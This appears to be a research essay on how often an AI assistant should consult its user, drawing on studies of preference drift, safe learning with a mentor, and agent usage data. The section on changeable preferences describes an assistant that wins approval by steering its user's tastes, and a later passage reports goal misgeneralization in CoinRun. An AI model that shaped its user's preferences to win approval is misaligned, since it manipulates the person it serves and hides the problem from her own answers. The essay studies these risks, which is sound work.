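People often give different answers to the same question within days. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. They analyzed 404 people who completed at least three sessions, out of a possible five, over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, including six that came up twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. (*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) had tried the same task earlier with groups of 30 and 82.)

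People were least consistent on pairs with many trade-offs, where they presumably had only a weak preference between the patients. If the same is true of hotels, much of this inconsistency is harmless, because when the sales manager likes two hotels about equally, it hardly matters which one the assistant books.

Some of the instability was more than noise. When Keswani and colleagues fitted a model to each person's answers from each session, the models agreed less the further apart the sessions were, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). Models trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were least stable on both measures than for the 147 most stable people. For the unstable group, models from three of the four sessions tested also got worse as the person answered more questions after training. An assistant's model of a user's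 preferences can therefore become outdated within days for some users, but remain much more accurate for others.

Many of the more consistent people relied on fewer facts about the patients in later sessions. They may have been tired, or worked out what mattered to them. An assistant should ignore a change due to tiredness and adopt one due to reflection, but the choices look the same in both cases. To tell the two causes apart, it would have to ask people for their reasons, which takes more of their time than answering yes or no.

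Longer studies have measured people's willingness to take risks. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data on 358 measures of it from 579,114 people. They estimated each measure's reliability, the share of the differences between people that isn't random error. It averaged 0.61 when people described their own attitude to risk and 0.25 when they chose between gambles or did similar tasks. For both kinds of measure, people's earlier and later results were less correlated the further apart they were taken. Self-descriptions were most stable in middle age, so an assistant may need to check in more often with a 20-year-old than a 50-year-old.

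These results support asking people about themselves rather than inferring their tastes from a few choices. However, a correlation compares people with each other, so it would stay high if everyone became more cautious at the same pace, even though every assistant's notes would go out of date.

### A steady rate of questions

We can work out how often an assistant should ask if preferences keep moving. Suppose the extra amount the sales manager would pay for a hotel near the client wanders at random, with a variance of q per decision. When she tells the assistant the current figure, its error falls to zero. After k more decisions, the expected squared error is qk. If the assistant asks every τ decisions, the squared error therefore averages about qτ/2. As in the earlier example, each decision loses S times the squared error and each question costs c, so the average cost per decision is

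c/τ + Sqτ/2

Longer intervals reduce the first part and increase the second. The total is smallest when the two are equal, at

τ = √(2c/(Sq))

If c and S are both 1 and q is 0.02, the assistant should ask the user one question every 10 decisions for as long as it works for her.

| Drift per decision (q) | Decisions between questions | Questions per 1,000 decisions | Cost per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
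| 0.02 | 10 | 100 | 0.2 |
| 0.005 | 20 | 50 | 0.1 |
| 0.0002 | 100 | 10 | 0.02 |
| 0 | no more questions | 0 | 0 |

With fixed preferences, the assistant in the earlier example needed 10 questions for 100 decisions and only 100 for 10,000. With q at 0.02, it still needs 10 for 100 decisions, but it needs 1,000 for 10,000. The number of questions halves only if the drift falls by three-quarters.

The formula assumes her answers are exact. If they vary from day to day as much as in the earlier example (σ = 1), the assistant has to combine each new answer with older ones that are going out of date, and the best interval between questions shortens from 10 decisions to about 6. This assistant would still ask more often in its first weeks, when it has no older answers to build on, but it would never stop asking.

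Preferences probably change with time, not with the number of bookings. Suppose the assistant's workload grows a hundredfold while the sales manager's tastes change no faster than before. Her tastes then change a hundredth as much between one decision and the next, so the assistant consults her on one decision in 100 instead of one in 10. She gets ten times as many questions per month, but waiting for her answers delays each piece of work much less. Drift therefore puts an assistant that makes many decisions a day at less of a disadvantage against a rival that never asks.

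Hanneke, Kanade and Yang (2015) find a similar square-root relationship when a preference weighs several features against each other. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* studies a learner that has to find the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable cases while the boundary moves. From one decision to the next, the right verdict changes on at most a fraction Δ of cases. With d features and evenly spread cases, and ignoring constants and logarithms, their learner gets about √(dΔ) of its decisions wrong and asks for the right verdict on about the same share, so quadrupling the drift doubles both. They prove that this many questions is enough, but a better learner might need fewer. For a simple case with two features, they also prove that no learner can guarantee that its share of mistakes will fall to zero unless the average drift does too.

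### Firms that look only now and then

Economists use a similar calculation to explain why firms are slow to change their prices. In *Monetary Shocks in Models with Inattentive Producers* (Alvarez, Lippi and Paciello, 2016), a firm's production cost wanders at random, and the firm has to pay to find out what it is. After each look, the firm sets its prices and decides when to look again. The longer it waits, the more it would gain from another look. This gain grows faster if the cost moves more or if a wrong price hurts profits more, just as the assistant's losses grow faster with a higher q or S.

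If the firm can't predict how much looking will cost in the future, it looks at regular intervals. The intervals vary when the firm can predict long periods of expensive looking. An assistant could likewise ask the sales manager less at the end of a quarter, when she is busy for weeks, and catch up afterward. Alvarez and colleagues also consider production costs that are more volatile in some periods than in others, which again makes the intervals vary. For the assistant, a volatile period might be the months after she changes jobs.

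*Inattentive Consumers* (Reis, 2004) applies the idea to households, which revise their spending plans only sporadically because gathering and processing information takes time and effort. In another family of models, based on the work of the economist Christopher Sims, people take in a limited amount of information in every period. An assistant can combine the two approaches by learning a little from each choice the sales manager makes and occasionally asking her a direct question.

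The firm in these models knows how fast its production cost changes, but the assistant doesn't know how fast the sales manager's preferences change. It can estimate q by comparing her answers over time, but if it stops asking because its estimate is zero, it gets no new answers that could correct the estimate.

### An assistant that stopped asking

Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, tested what happens when an agent's notes go out of date. They simulated 40 users of a household robot, who made requests such as "bring me my favorite drink", and 20 online shoppers. Each experiment had four phases:

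1. The agent starts with no notes and learns each user's preferences.
2. It serves the same users in new situations, without feedback.
3. The users' preferences change, and the agent goes through the tasks from phase 1 again.
4. It serves the changed users in new situations, again without feedback.

The changes were drastic. One household user who had wanted herbal tea when drowsy now wanted an energy drink. The researchers also reshuffled which product features each shopper liked and disliked.

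The agents differed in how they could learn in phases 1 and 3. One could ask a question before acting, one received corrections after its mistakes, and one had both. A fourth kept no notes. The agents could ask at most one question per task. The table gives the share of tasks they got right in phases 2 and 4.

| Agent | Household, before the change | Household, after | Shopping, before the change | Shopping, after |
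|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions beforehand only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Questions and corrections | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the household task, the agent that only asked beforehand fell from 54.1% to 35.7% when preferences changed, which is worse than having no memory. It had stopped asking because its notes left no ambiguity. In one example, a user called Avery had told it that herbal tea was their favorite drink. Avery later switched to coffee, but the agent read its note and picked up the tea. The agents that received corrections found out about the coffee after a mistake, and they did about as well after the change as before it.

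After the preferences changed, the advantage of having corrections as well as questions roughly doubled in both tasks, from 16 to 33 percentage points for the household robot and from 7 to 14 for shopping. In the shopping task, every agent with a memory did much better after the change, including the one that only asked questions. The agent with no memory also improved in the household task, presumably because the new preferences happened to be closer to what a model would guess.

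These agents ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model, but the household result was much the same with GPT-4.1. A newer model wouldn't necessarily do better, because Avery's request and the notes contained no sign of a change. The setup exaggerates the problem, since real people rarely reverse all their tastes at once, and most would complain about the tea. But the simulated users' corrections were unusually helpful. Avery explained that they used to prefer herbal tea and now preferred coffee, which is more than many people in Tang and colleagues' planning study told the assistant.

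### Why it couldn't notice

Liang and colleagues prove two propositions that explain these results. One covers an agent that never asks because its notes always seem sufficient. Suppose Avery switches from tea to coffee at a random point in 100 requests. The requests look the same no matter when the switch happens, so without corrections the agent can't tell when to switch. Its best plan is to change to coffee halfway through, and it will still be wrong about 25 times on average. With 1,000 requests, it would be wrong about 250 times. If the agent learns the right drink from a correction after its first mistake, it makes at most one mistake per change.

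The other proposition covers preferences that stay the same but leave some requests ambiguous. If the agent never asks questions, its expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of ambiguous requests. Suppose instead that 20 requests in 100 are ambiguous and the agent asks k questions before each of them. If every question has m possible answers and each answer divides the chance of a mistake by m, the expected number of mistakes is at most 20/mᵏ, or 1.25 with two four-way questions. Asking therefore prevents mistakes that corrections can only repair afterward, though the agent can still learn from corrections about changes in preferences that it would never think to ask about.

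The proposition about Avery's switch holds only if the agent never asks when it is confident. An agent that asked about drinks every tenth time, however confident it was, would find out about the coffee without making many mistakes or needing any corrections. So an assistant can keep up with its user without corrections, as long as it has some source of information that doesn't depend on how confident it is.

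### What it costs to notice a change

Of these sources, corrections usually take the least of the user's time, because the user speaks up only when something is wrong. Suppose the sales manager changes her mind about flights once every 500 decisions. Each wrong booking is as bad as having to answer 10 questions, and correcting it takes as much of her time as answering one. The average loss per decision, measured in questions, is as follows.

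| How the assistant finds out | Cost per decision |
|---|---|
| It asks every 10 decisions | 0.19 |
| It asks at random, about one decision in seven | 0.26 |
| She corrects every wrong booking | 0.02 |
| She corrects one wrong booking in five | 0.10 |

Asking every 10 decisions is the best regular schedule here, but she would answer about 50 questions for each time her preferences changed, so nearly all her answers would be "same as before". Relying on her corrections works better as long as she reports at least about 10% of wrong bookings. She could report fewer than that, since people let some mistakes pass, as they did in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. Corrections also come too late for mistakes that can't be undone.

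Randomly timed questions are less efficient than regularly spaced ones because some of the gaps between them are long. But they give a fair sample of all the assistant's decisions, as do the random checks Christiano proposed.

Another remedy is to let notes expire. In Hossain and colleagues' system, confidence in a note fades unless new evidence supports it. It halves in about 69 days for notes about lasting traits, about a week for notes about a particular project, and less than a day and a half for notes about the task at hand. When the system learned these rates itself, the three rates became more alike, and the share of real preference changes it followed fell by 3.1 percentage points.

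An assistant with 50 notes about lasting traits would ask more than 260 questions a year if it asked again whenever a note had lost half its weight, which would be tiresome. The sales manager might prefer a single question every few months about whether anything has changed, although she'd have to remember what the assistant has noted about her.

Hossain and colleagues limit the burden by having the system ask only when it is unsure what to do with new information. A question is worthwhile under their rule if the burden of asking plus the chance of a wrong answer is smaller than the chance of making a mistake without asking. They set the threshold to allow at most one question in 12 interactions, and the system asked in 7.8% of interactions. Without the questions, the share of real changes it followed was 3.6 percentage points lower. This doesn't help with Avery's coffee, because the system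 gets no new information until someone mentions it.

Hanneke and colleagues avoid fixed expiry dates for old answers. One of their learners uses the longest run of recent answers that a single rule fits with few errors, and ignores anything older. It uses a long record when preferences are stable, and soon uses only the recent part after a sudden change. It doesn't need to know the rate of drift in advance, but it has to be told the right verdict after every decision, which few users would put up with.

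The assistant can also save its questions for times when a change is likely. *Active learning for data streams* (2023) describes programs that ask at a low base rate, ask more often when a detector warns of drift, and then return to the base rate. Life events can also signal a change. *HorizonBench* (2026) ties every change in a simulated user's preferences to an event that implies the new preference before the user states it. It also includes the old preference among the possible answers to test whether a model still relies on it. An assistant that saw parental leave in the sales manager's calendar could ask about early flights before booking more hotel nights.

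When the assistant learns that a preference has changed, it has to replace the old note and then use the new one. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) follows one simulated user whose tastes in food change over 20 tasks. A memory that crossed out her old tastes and kept a revised summary earned 0.18 more reward than one that searched her past records. The second memory often contained the right preference but failed to retrieve it. With a memory like that, the sales manager would have to keep repeating the same correction.

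### When the assistant changes the preference

All these remedies assume that the user's preferences change for reasons outside the assistant's control. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) studies what happens when the AI can influence them. In its model, the standard by which a person judges outcomes can change in response to what the AI does, so the same outcome can be good by her later standard and bad by her earlier one. Most models of decision-making instead use one fixed standard for every outcome.

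Suppose the sales manager values a night in an independent hotel at 8 and a night in a chain hotel at 5. The assistant books chains because they are easier to compare. After a year, she has got used to them and values chains at 9 and independents at 4. The assistant is doing well by her current standard, but by her original one, each night is worth 3 less than a night in an independent hotel. If the assistant asks which she prefers, she will truthfully answer "chains", so asking her can't reveal the problem.

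The paper shows that existing methods for aligning AI may reward questionable influence of this kind. For example, an assistant trained to win its user's approval could do so by making her easier to please. The paper also compares eight definitions of what it means to serve someone whose preferences can change. Each can either permit influence people would object to or make the AI too cautious to be practical.

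Influence can also make consultation look concentrated at the start when it isn't. As the sales manager gets used to chains, the assistant predicts her choices better, she corrects it less, and it passes any random check. It asks fewer questions, even though it has learned nothing about what she originally wanted.

The assistant could test for some kinds of influence without asking her. For example, it could vary the order of the flights it lists and see whether she chooses the 6 a.m. flight mainly when it comes first. Finding out whether a year of chain hotels had changed her taste would be harder, because the assistant would have to book her into some independent hotels again, and she might not enjoy them at first.

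## Situations the assistant has not met before

The fourth premise is that later decisions resemble earlier ones. Suppose the assistant has booked 50 trips within the United States and rarely needs to ask the sales manager anything. Then her company sends her to Tokyo. Her preferences haven't changed, but the assistant has no record of whether she would pay for business class on a 13-hour flight or want a day to recover before the meeting.

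### Why old answers may not settle a new case

The right choice in a new case can depend on something that never varied before. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a simple example from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent tended to run past it to the end. "Get the coin" and "move right" had fit every training level equally well, so more levels of the same kind wouldn't have helped. A little variation did help in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), where an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level later found them anywhere. Similarly, the sales manager has flown economy 50 times, but never for more than six hours, so her record fits both "she flies economy" and "she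 flies economy on short flights".

A new case can also force a trade-off that the user has never faced. Suppose each of the 50 hotels she has chosen was both the nearest to her client and the cheapest. She might be willing to pay nothing extra for a shorter walk, or as much as $500. If the nearest hotel in Tokyo costs $300 more than one a mile away, the assistant can't tell from those choices which she would take.

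The same person may even want opposite things in different settings. *PREFDISCO* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who wants technical language when she studies medicine for an exam but plain language when she has a medical emergency herself. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that an assistant can therefore know a user well and still have to learn from scratch what they want in a new setting.

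How quickly an assistant stops meeting new kinds of cases depends on how often the rare kinds come up. If one answer from the user settles each kind, and there are 100 equally common kinds, 37% of decisions are still new after the first 100, but almost none are after 1,000. If there are instead endlessly many kinds, with the most common making up 61% of decisions, the next 15%, the next 7%, and so on, only about 7% of decisions are new after the first 100, but 0.7% still are after 10,000. The rate of new cases keeps falling in both examples, but in the second, the total number of questions never stops growing because there are always rarer kinds left to meet.

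### Mistakes that can't be undone

If the assistant picks the wrong hotel in Tokyo, the sales manager can correct it. If it makes a serious error on a visa application, she may miss the meeting and lose the client. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study how an assistant could learn when some mistakes are irreparable, which is what they mean by "catastrophe". In their model, each decision goes as follows:

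1. The assistant sees a situation, described by n numbers, such as the length of a flight and its price.
2. It either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what they would do.
3. The action carries some chance of catastrophe. The assistant never observes this chance, so it can learn only from the mentor.

The chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is the product of the chances of avoiding it at each decision, so small risks add up. If each decision carries a 1 in 100,000 risk, the chance of making a million decisions without a catastrophe is about 0.005%. The assistant succeeds if, as it makes more decisions, its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's and the share of decisions on which it consults the mentor approaches zero.

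To have any hope of this, the assistant has to be able to apply an answer to similar cases. Plaut and colleagues assume that if it copies what the mentor did in situation x′ when it is really in situation x, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most

L · ‖x − x′‖

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two situations and L is a constant. They also assume that the mentor follows a fixed rule, which excludes preference drift.

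### Why similarity isn't enough

Their first theorem shows that an assistant whose consultation rate falls towards zero is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. This holds even if the assistant knows every future situation in advance.

To prove this, Plaut and colleagues place the situations on a line from 0 to 1 and divide it into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and a coin flip decides which. The danger is greatest in the middle of the section and disappears at its edges. Nearby cases are alike, as the model requires, but an answer about one section gives no information about the next.

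Suppose the assistant asks g questions over T decisions, and there are 2g sections. It can ask about at most half of them. In the rest it has to guess and is wrong half the time, so about a quarter of its decisions are mistakes. If L is 1, the average risk per mistake is 1/(8g). The total risk is about T/(32g), which depends only on the consultation rate, g/T.

| Consultation rate | Rough chance of avoiding catastrophe |
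|---|---|
| 10% | 73% |
| 1% | 4% |
| 0.1% | less than 1 in a trillion |

An assistant in this position has to keep asking at a constant rate for as long as it works. But real preferences aren't set separately and at random for each flight length, so someone who wants business class on a 13-hour flight will probably want it on a 14-hour flight too. The theorem shows that the assistant also needs some limit on how complicated the mentor's rule can be.

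### When the mentor's rule is learnable

The second theorem adds such a limit. The assistant now knows a set of rules that includes the mentor's and has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of cases for which the set contains a rule for every possible combination of answers. The set of possible price limits for the sales manager has a VC dimension of 1, because no limit would make her refuse a $200 room and accept the same room at $300. The sections on the line have no finite VC dimension, because there can be any number of them and each can have either answer, regardless of the others.

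If chance also has enough influence over which cases come up, Plaut and colleagues prove that the assistant can succeed on both counts. (With a stricter limit on the set of rules, the cases can come in any order.) Their algorithm works like this:

1. It gives each rule a weight and picks one at random, favoring rules with more weight. That rule proposes an action.
2. With a fixed probability, it asks the mentor anyway and lowers the weight of the rules that were wrong.
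3. It compares the present case with earlier ones that it asked about because they were unfamiliar, looking only at those where the mentor took the proposed action. If even the nearest is too far away, it asks.
4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

The random questions limit how many mistakes the assistant makes, and the questions about unfamiliar cases limit how dangerous each mistake can be. An assistant that had asked about economy seats on flights of up to six hours would ask again about a 13-hour flight, but might not ask about a flight of six and a half hours.

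### How slowly the rate falls

If we leave out constants and logarithms, Plaut and colleagues' bound on the consultation rate over T decisions is

T^(−1/(4n+2))

With a million decisions, this upper bound is 10% if situations differ in one respect (n = 1) and 72% if they differ in ten. A better algorithm might need fewer questions, but this one can't do better, because its random questions alone come at this rate.

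The algorithm keeps the probability of a random question the same throughout, so these questions don't come mainly at the start. It sets the probability from the total number of decisions, which must be known in advance. If that number is unknown, the assistant can plan for a short period and double the period's length each time it runs out, so the rate of random questions falls in steps. With ten features, each doubling lowers the rate by less than 2%.

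The questions about unfamiliar cases are more concentrated at the start, because each answer also covers similar cases. But the number of answers needed grows quickly with the number of features. If the assistant needs an answer for every tenth of each feature's range, it needs 10 answers for one feature and 10 billion for ten. The bound on the number of questions also grows with how much the cases vary. If they vary twice as much in every feature, the bound doubles for one feature and rises about a thousandfold for ten. The problem should be smaller for real trips, because many features go together. Long flights, for instance, also tend to be expensive and cross time zones.

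Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to assistants whose actions determine which situations they face next, with no way to start again. The first model compares the assistant and the mentor in the same situations, so an assistant that had already ruined everything could still look as good as the mentor from then on. In the new model, each is judged on the situations its own actions lead to. The researchers prove that the assistant can still come to do nearly as well per decision as the mentor while its consultation rate goes to zero. They also improve the bound on the rate to T^(−1/(2n+2)), again leaving out constants and logarithms.

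| Features (n) | Rate over a million decisions, 2024 bound | Rate over a million decisions, 2025 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 2 | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | 53% | 32% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |

Even with the better bound, an assistant facing ten features would need about 10⁴⁴ decisions to bring the rate down to 1%. The researchers call the bounds "only barely sublinear" when n is large. They expect that giving the assistant some initial data would help a lot, since it would no longer have to cover the whole space by asking.

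Other designs have the assistant hand over control in risky situations. The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) returns control to a mentor when it is uncertain enough that pursuing its goal seems risky. The paper proves that, averaged over time, the agent does about as well as its best mentor. If no mentor is available, the assistant can decline to act. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, proves that this isn't enough if every case is far from the familiar ones, because the assistant then has no safe way to learn. Declining can also leave the user's task undone. An assistant that declined to fill in the visa form would ask no questions, but the sales manager would be unable to travel to Tokyo.

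### Whether learned preferences carry over

The assistant in these theorems starts with no knowledge and judges similarity by distance. A language model can instead put what it learns into words, and a rule such as "always serve drinks cold" applies to drinks the model has never come across.

Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, built an assistant called CLIPR that questions the user at the start, writes down a short list of rules, and asks again only if its accuracy drops unexpectedly. In a study with 30 people, it first asked up to five open-ended questions about their preferences in the kitchen. It then made choices in 14 familiar situations and 41 unfamiliar ones, which introduced new objects or social settings or took place outside the kitchen. It chose correctly in 84.0% of the familiar situations and 87.3%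 of the unfamiliar ones.

This is encouraging for the fourth premise, but the unfamiliar situations were probably easier. Two other methods' scores rose even more on them, from 69.5% to 85.3% and from 61.4% to 80.5%. All the situations also drew on the same seven preferences, such as hot or cold drinks and healthy or indulgent food. The study shows that a preference can carry over to new objects and settings, but it doesn't test situations that depend on a preference the user has never revealed. The assistant also learned from the user whether each choice was right, so it could tell when its rules were failing.

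CLIPR did worse when there was more to learn. In a simulated house-tidying test, which involved preferences about where many different objects belong, it chose correctly 47.8% of the time, compared with 28.0% for a model with no information about the user.

The *PREFDISCO* test is harder because each simulated user's preferences depend on the problem. A user might care about a few of 20 to 25 things, such as how much jargon an explanation contains. The researchers gave 21 models problems in areas such as mathematics, medicine and social reasoning. Each model answered once without trying to personalize and once after a chance to ask the user up to five questions. In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and task (29%), the personalized answers suited the users worse than the generic ones.

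The models asked only about 1.5 questions on average, and those that asked more tended to do better. Li and colleagues suspect that many models overcorrected, changing parts of the answer that were already fine. The test used models from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

### What a model already knows about people

A situation can be absent from the assistant's records of one user and still be common among people in general. A user may never have flown to Tokyo, but many people have, and a language model has been trained on accounts of their trips. This knowledge can reduce the number of questions in two ways.

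An assistant can learn more from each answer a user gives if it knows which preferences tend to go together. Bose and colleagues' system learns this from other people's complete profiles. For instance, people who want detailed explanations often also want worked examples. The system then asks a new user a few questions and predicts the rest of their preferences. In tests with simulated users on unfamiliar problems, its responses matched 80.8% of what users wanted, compared with 68.5% for a model trained by trial and error to ask questions. That model also needed 2.5 to more than 15 times as many questions.

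General knowledge can also give the assistant a better first guess. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) asked a language model to estimate trade-offs, such as how much a traveler would pay to save an hour. They used the estimates to predict choices that people had made in seven earlier studies. In one study, Swiss travelers chose between their usual train or car and a high-speed underground train that had been proposed but not built. The model's estimates predicted 62.5% of these choices correctly, compared with 35% for random guessing. Across the seven studies, the first guesses were 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate than those of a method with no prior knowledge.

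Most of the benefit came from knowing about the kind of choice, such as how people generally weigh time against money. In most of the studies, facts about the individual added little. The benefit was often brief. In three studies, the method with no prior knowledge became just as accurate after seeing the user make one choice, so general knowledge saved only about one question. It helped for longer in some of the other studies.

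The model was also far too confident in its estimates. Arcanjo and colleagues had to widen the plausible ranges it gave for each trade-off about 16-fold before the method could learn from the user's choices at a reasonable speed. An assistant that relied on such narrow ranges would have little reason to ask, even in a country where it had never booked anything for this user. These figures come from a fairly small model, Qwen3-32B, and may not hold for the strongest models.

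### Noticing that a case is new

Plaut and colleagues' algorithms need a perfect way to measure how far a case is from earlier ones, which the researchers acknowledge nobody has. An experiment with the video game CoinRun shows what can go wrong without it. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues trained an agent with the coin always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin and let the agent ask an expert for help. At first, the agent asked when it was unsure what to do next. It rarely asked when it came across the coin in an unusual place, and mostly asked when it reached the far wall, after it had missed the coin.

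The researchers then tried a program that detects unusual images. This worked better, but only about as well as asking at random moments. Further tests suggested that the agent's internal picture of the game didn't include the coin. The coin's position had never mattered in training, so tracking it would not have helped the agent. The full image did contain the information needed to decide when to ask, though the agent had not learned to use it. When the researchers trained a program on the new levels to make that decision from the full image, it asked only when the coin was in view.

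A language model knows much more about the world than this small game agent, and it would know that Tokyo is far away. But it could easily miss that its notes about the user come only from short domestic trips. The assistant could guard against this by recording what each note is based on. "Flies economy (50 flights, none over six hours)" shows that the note may not apply to Tokyo, while "flies economy" doesn't. But this helps only with features that the assistant thinks to record. If every hotel so far has had a desk and the notes never mention desks, the assistant could book a room without one and notice nothing unusual. Christiano's random checks would sometimes catch this.

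## Higher stakes and longer tasks

The fifth premise is that the stakes don't rise faster than the assistant learns. In the hotel example, Rob stopped asking once he believed the hotel was worth between −10 and 30 to Alice, because an answer would gain only 1.25 on average and answering took time worth 2 to her. Now suppose Alice wants to stay ten nights instead of one. Every value is ten times as large, so an answer would gain 12.5 on average, but answering still takes time worth only 2. Rob should start asking again, although he has forgotten nothing and Alice's tastes haven't changed.

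### How sure is sure enough

The bigger the decision, the surer Rob has to be before he stops asking. If a night at the hotel is worth 10 to Alice on average and a question costs 2, he should stop at these points:

| Length of stay | Belief about one night | Chance Alice says no |
|---|---|---|
| 1 night | −13.8 to 33.8 | 29% |
| 10 nights | −3.3 to 23.3 | 12% |
| 100 nights | −0.9 to 20.9 | 4% |
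| 1,000 nights | −0.3 to 20.3 | 1.4% |

Each time the stakes rise tenfold, the largest chance of a "no" that Rob can ignore shrinks by a factor of two or three. If each answer halved the chance of a "no", he would need only one or two more answers each time. He would need many more if Alice's answers varied from day to day.

The cost of asking may grow too, since Alice will want to think longer about a ten-night stay. If it also rose tenfold, to 20, it would still exceed the gain of 12.5, and Rob still shouldn't ask. But approving a $30,000 block of hotel rooms takes far less than 3,000 times as long as approving a $10 sandwich, so large decisions are usually more worth asking about.

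Sometimes only the possible losses grow, for example when the hotel won't give a refund. If a bad booking did ten times the harm and a good one was worth the same as before, booking without asking would be worth −1.25 on average. Rob would then have to choose between asking Alice and not booking.

### How many more questions

In both earlier formulas, for fixed and drifting preferences, the number of questions worth asking grows with the square root of the stakes, S. The table uses the same values as before, with slow drift (q = 0.0002) in the last column.

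| Stakes (S) | Fixed preferences: questions for 10,000 decisions | Drifting preferences: questions per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 4 | 200 | 20 |
| 25 | 500 | 50 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100 |

If the user's preferences are fixed, a rise in stakes causes a burst of questions. Suppose an assistant already has 100 answers when the stakes quadruple, with 10,000 decisions still ahead. It should ask another 100 questions right away and then stop again. If preferences drift, it should instead ask questions at twice the previous rate and continue at that rate.

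An assistant that expects the stakes to rise should ask more in its first weeks, because the early answers will also help with the bigger decisions. This holds only if the user can already say what she will want when those decisions come. The sales manager, for example, may have no idea yet how she would like a conference to run.

The number of questions also depends on the number of decisions. In the earlier example, the sales manager answered 10 questions about 100 decisions. If her preferences and the stakes of each decision stayed the same, she would answer 100 questions about 10,000 decisions. At two minutes per question, that would take more than three hours instead of 20 minutes. If the stakes of each decision also rose a hundredfold, she would have to answer 1,000 questions, which is again one for every ten decisions. With fixed preferences, the number of questions per decision falls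 only if the number of decisions grows faster than the stakes of each one.

As an assistant takes on larger jobs, it may well need to ask its user about a smaller share of its decisions, because most of the decisions in a large job are small. Planning a conference involves choosing a city and a budget, but also the font on the name badges. An assistant planning one will face a few decisions with much higher stakes and many with lower stakes, and it can ask only about those with higher stakes.

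### Early mistakes in a long task

Early decisions matter more in a long task, because more work builds on them. Suppose the assistant is 95% sure that the sales manager means Portland, Oregon, rather than Portland, Maine, and that nobody would notice a mistake until the work was finished. On average, guessing would waste one step of a 20-step flight search, but 50 steps of a conference plan that takes 1,000. If asking a question is as bad as wasting ten steps, the assistant should guess when searching for flights and ask before planning the conference, even though it is equally sure in both cases.

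Long tasks also give an assistant more chances to make a mistake. An assistant that gets each decision right 99% of the time has about a 90% chance of making no mistakes in ten decisions, but only a 55% chance in 60. To have a 90% chance over 60 decisions, it could make only about one mistake in every 570. This matters most when one mistake spoils the whole job, as with a visa application but not with name badges.

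Even so, longer tasks can lower the consultation rate. One question about the city covers all 1,000 steps of the conference task, while fifty separate flight searches totaling 1,000 steps might need a question each.

### What people now hand over

People are giving agents longer jobs. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the share requesting at least one job of more than an hour had reached 70.2% by May.

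The value of the work has grown more slowly. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model estimated what each job would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average rose by 27%. If stakes grew at the same pace, the square-root rule would justify only about 13% more questions. But price is a rough guide to stakes, because a low-priced job can still cause costly damage. Anthropic's earlier study of agent autonomy estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). However, nearly half of the actions in that study were in software engineering, where people can usually test the work before they rely on it.

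That earlier study also suggests that agents consult users more on harder tasks. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted more on complex tasks, but the agent's questions increased faster and outnumbered the interruptions. The most complex tasks presumably involve far more than twice as many decisions, so the agent could still have asked less often per decision. Anthropic warns that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments, and that features such as its planning mode may affect how often it asks.

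### Five explanations for the same figures

Experienced users of Claude Code more often let it run without approving each action, but they also interrupt it in a larger share of turns. At least five changes could explain this pattern, and we would expect each to show up differently in the data.

| Possible cause | Approvals | Interruptions | Agent's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent learns the user's preferences | little change | fall | fall |
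| Users trust the agent more | fall | rise | little change |
| Models improve | little change | fall | could rise or fall |
| Tasks get harder | little change | rise | rise |
| Users change a setting | fall | rise | little change |
| What Anthropic reports | fall | rise | no figures by experience |

Trust and changed settings are consistent with both trends, since a user who stops approving each action leaves more actions running that they may need to interrupt. Harder tasks could add to the interruptions. If the agent is also learning its users' preferences, these other changes hide the effect of that learning.

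Anthropic interprets the gradual rise in auto-approval among Claude Code users as a steady buildup of trust, but it could also come from each user changing a setting once, at different times. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before every file change and command, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains, and a user can switch this off at any time. If some users did so after 20 sessions and others after 500, the average would still rise gradually.

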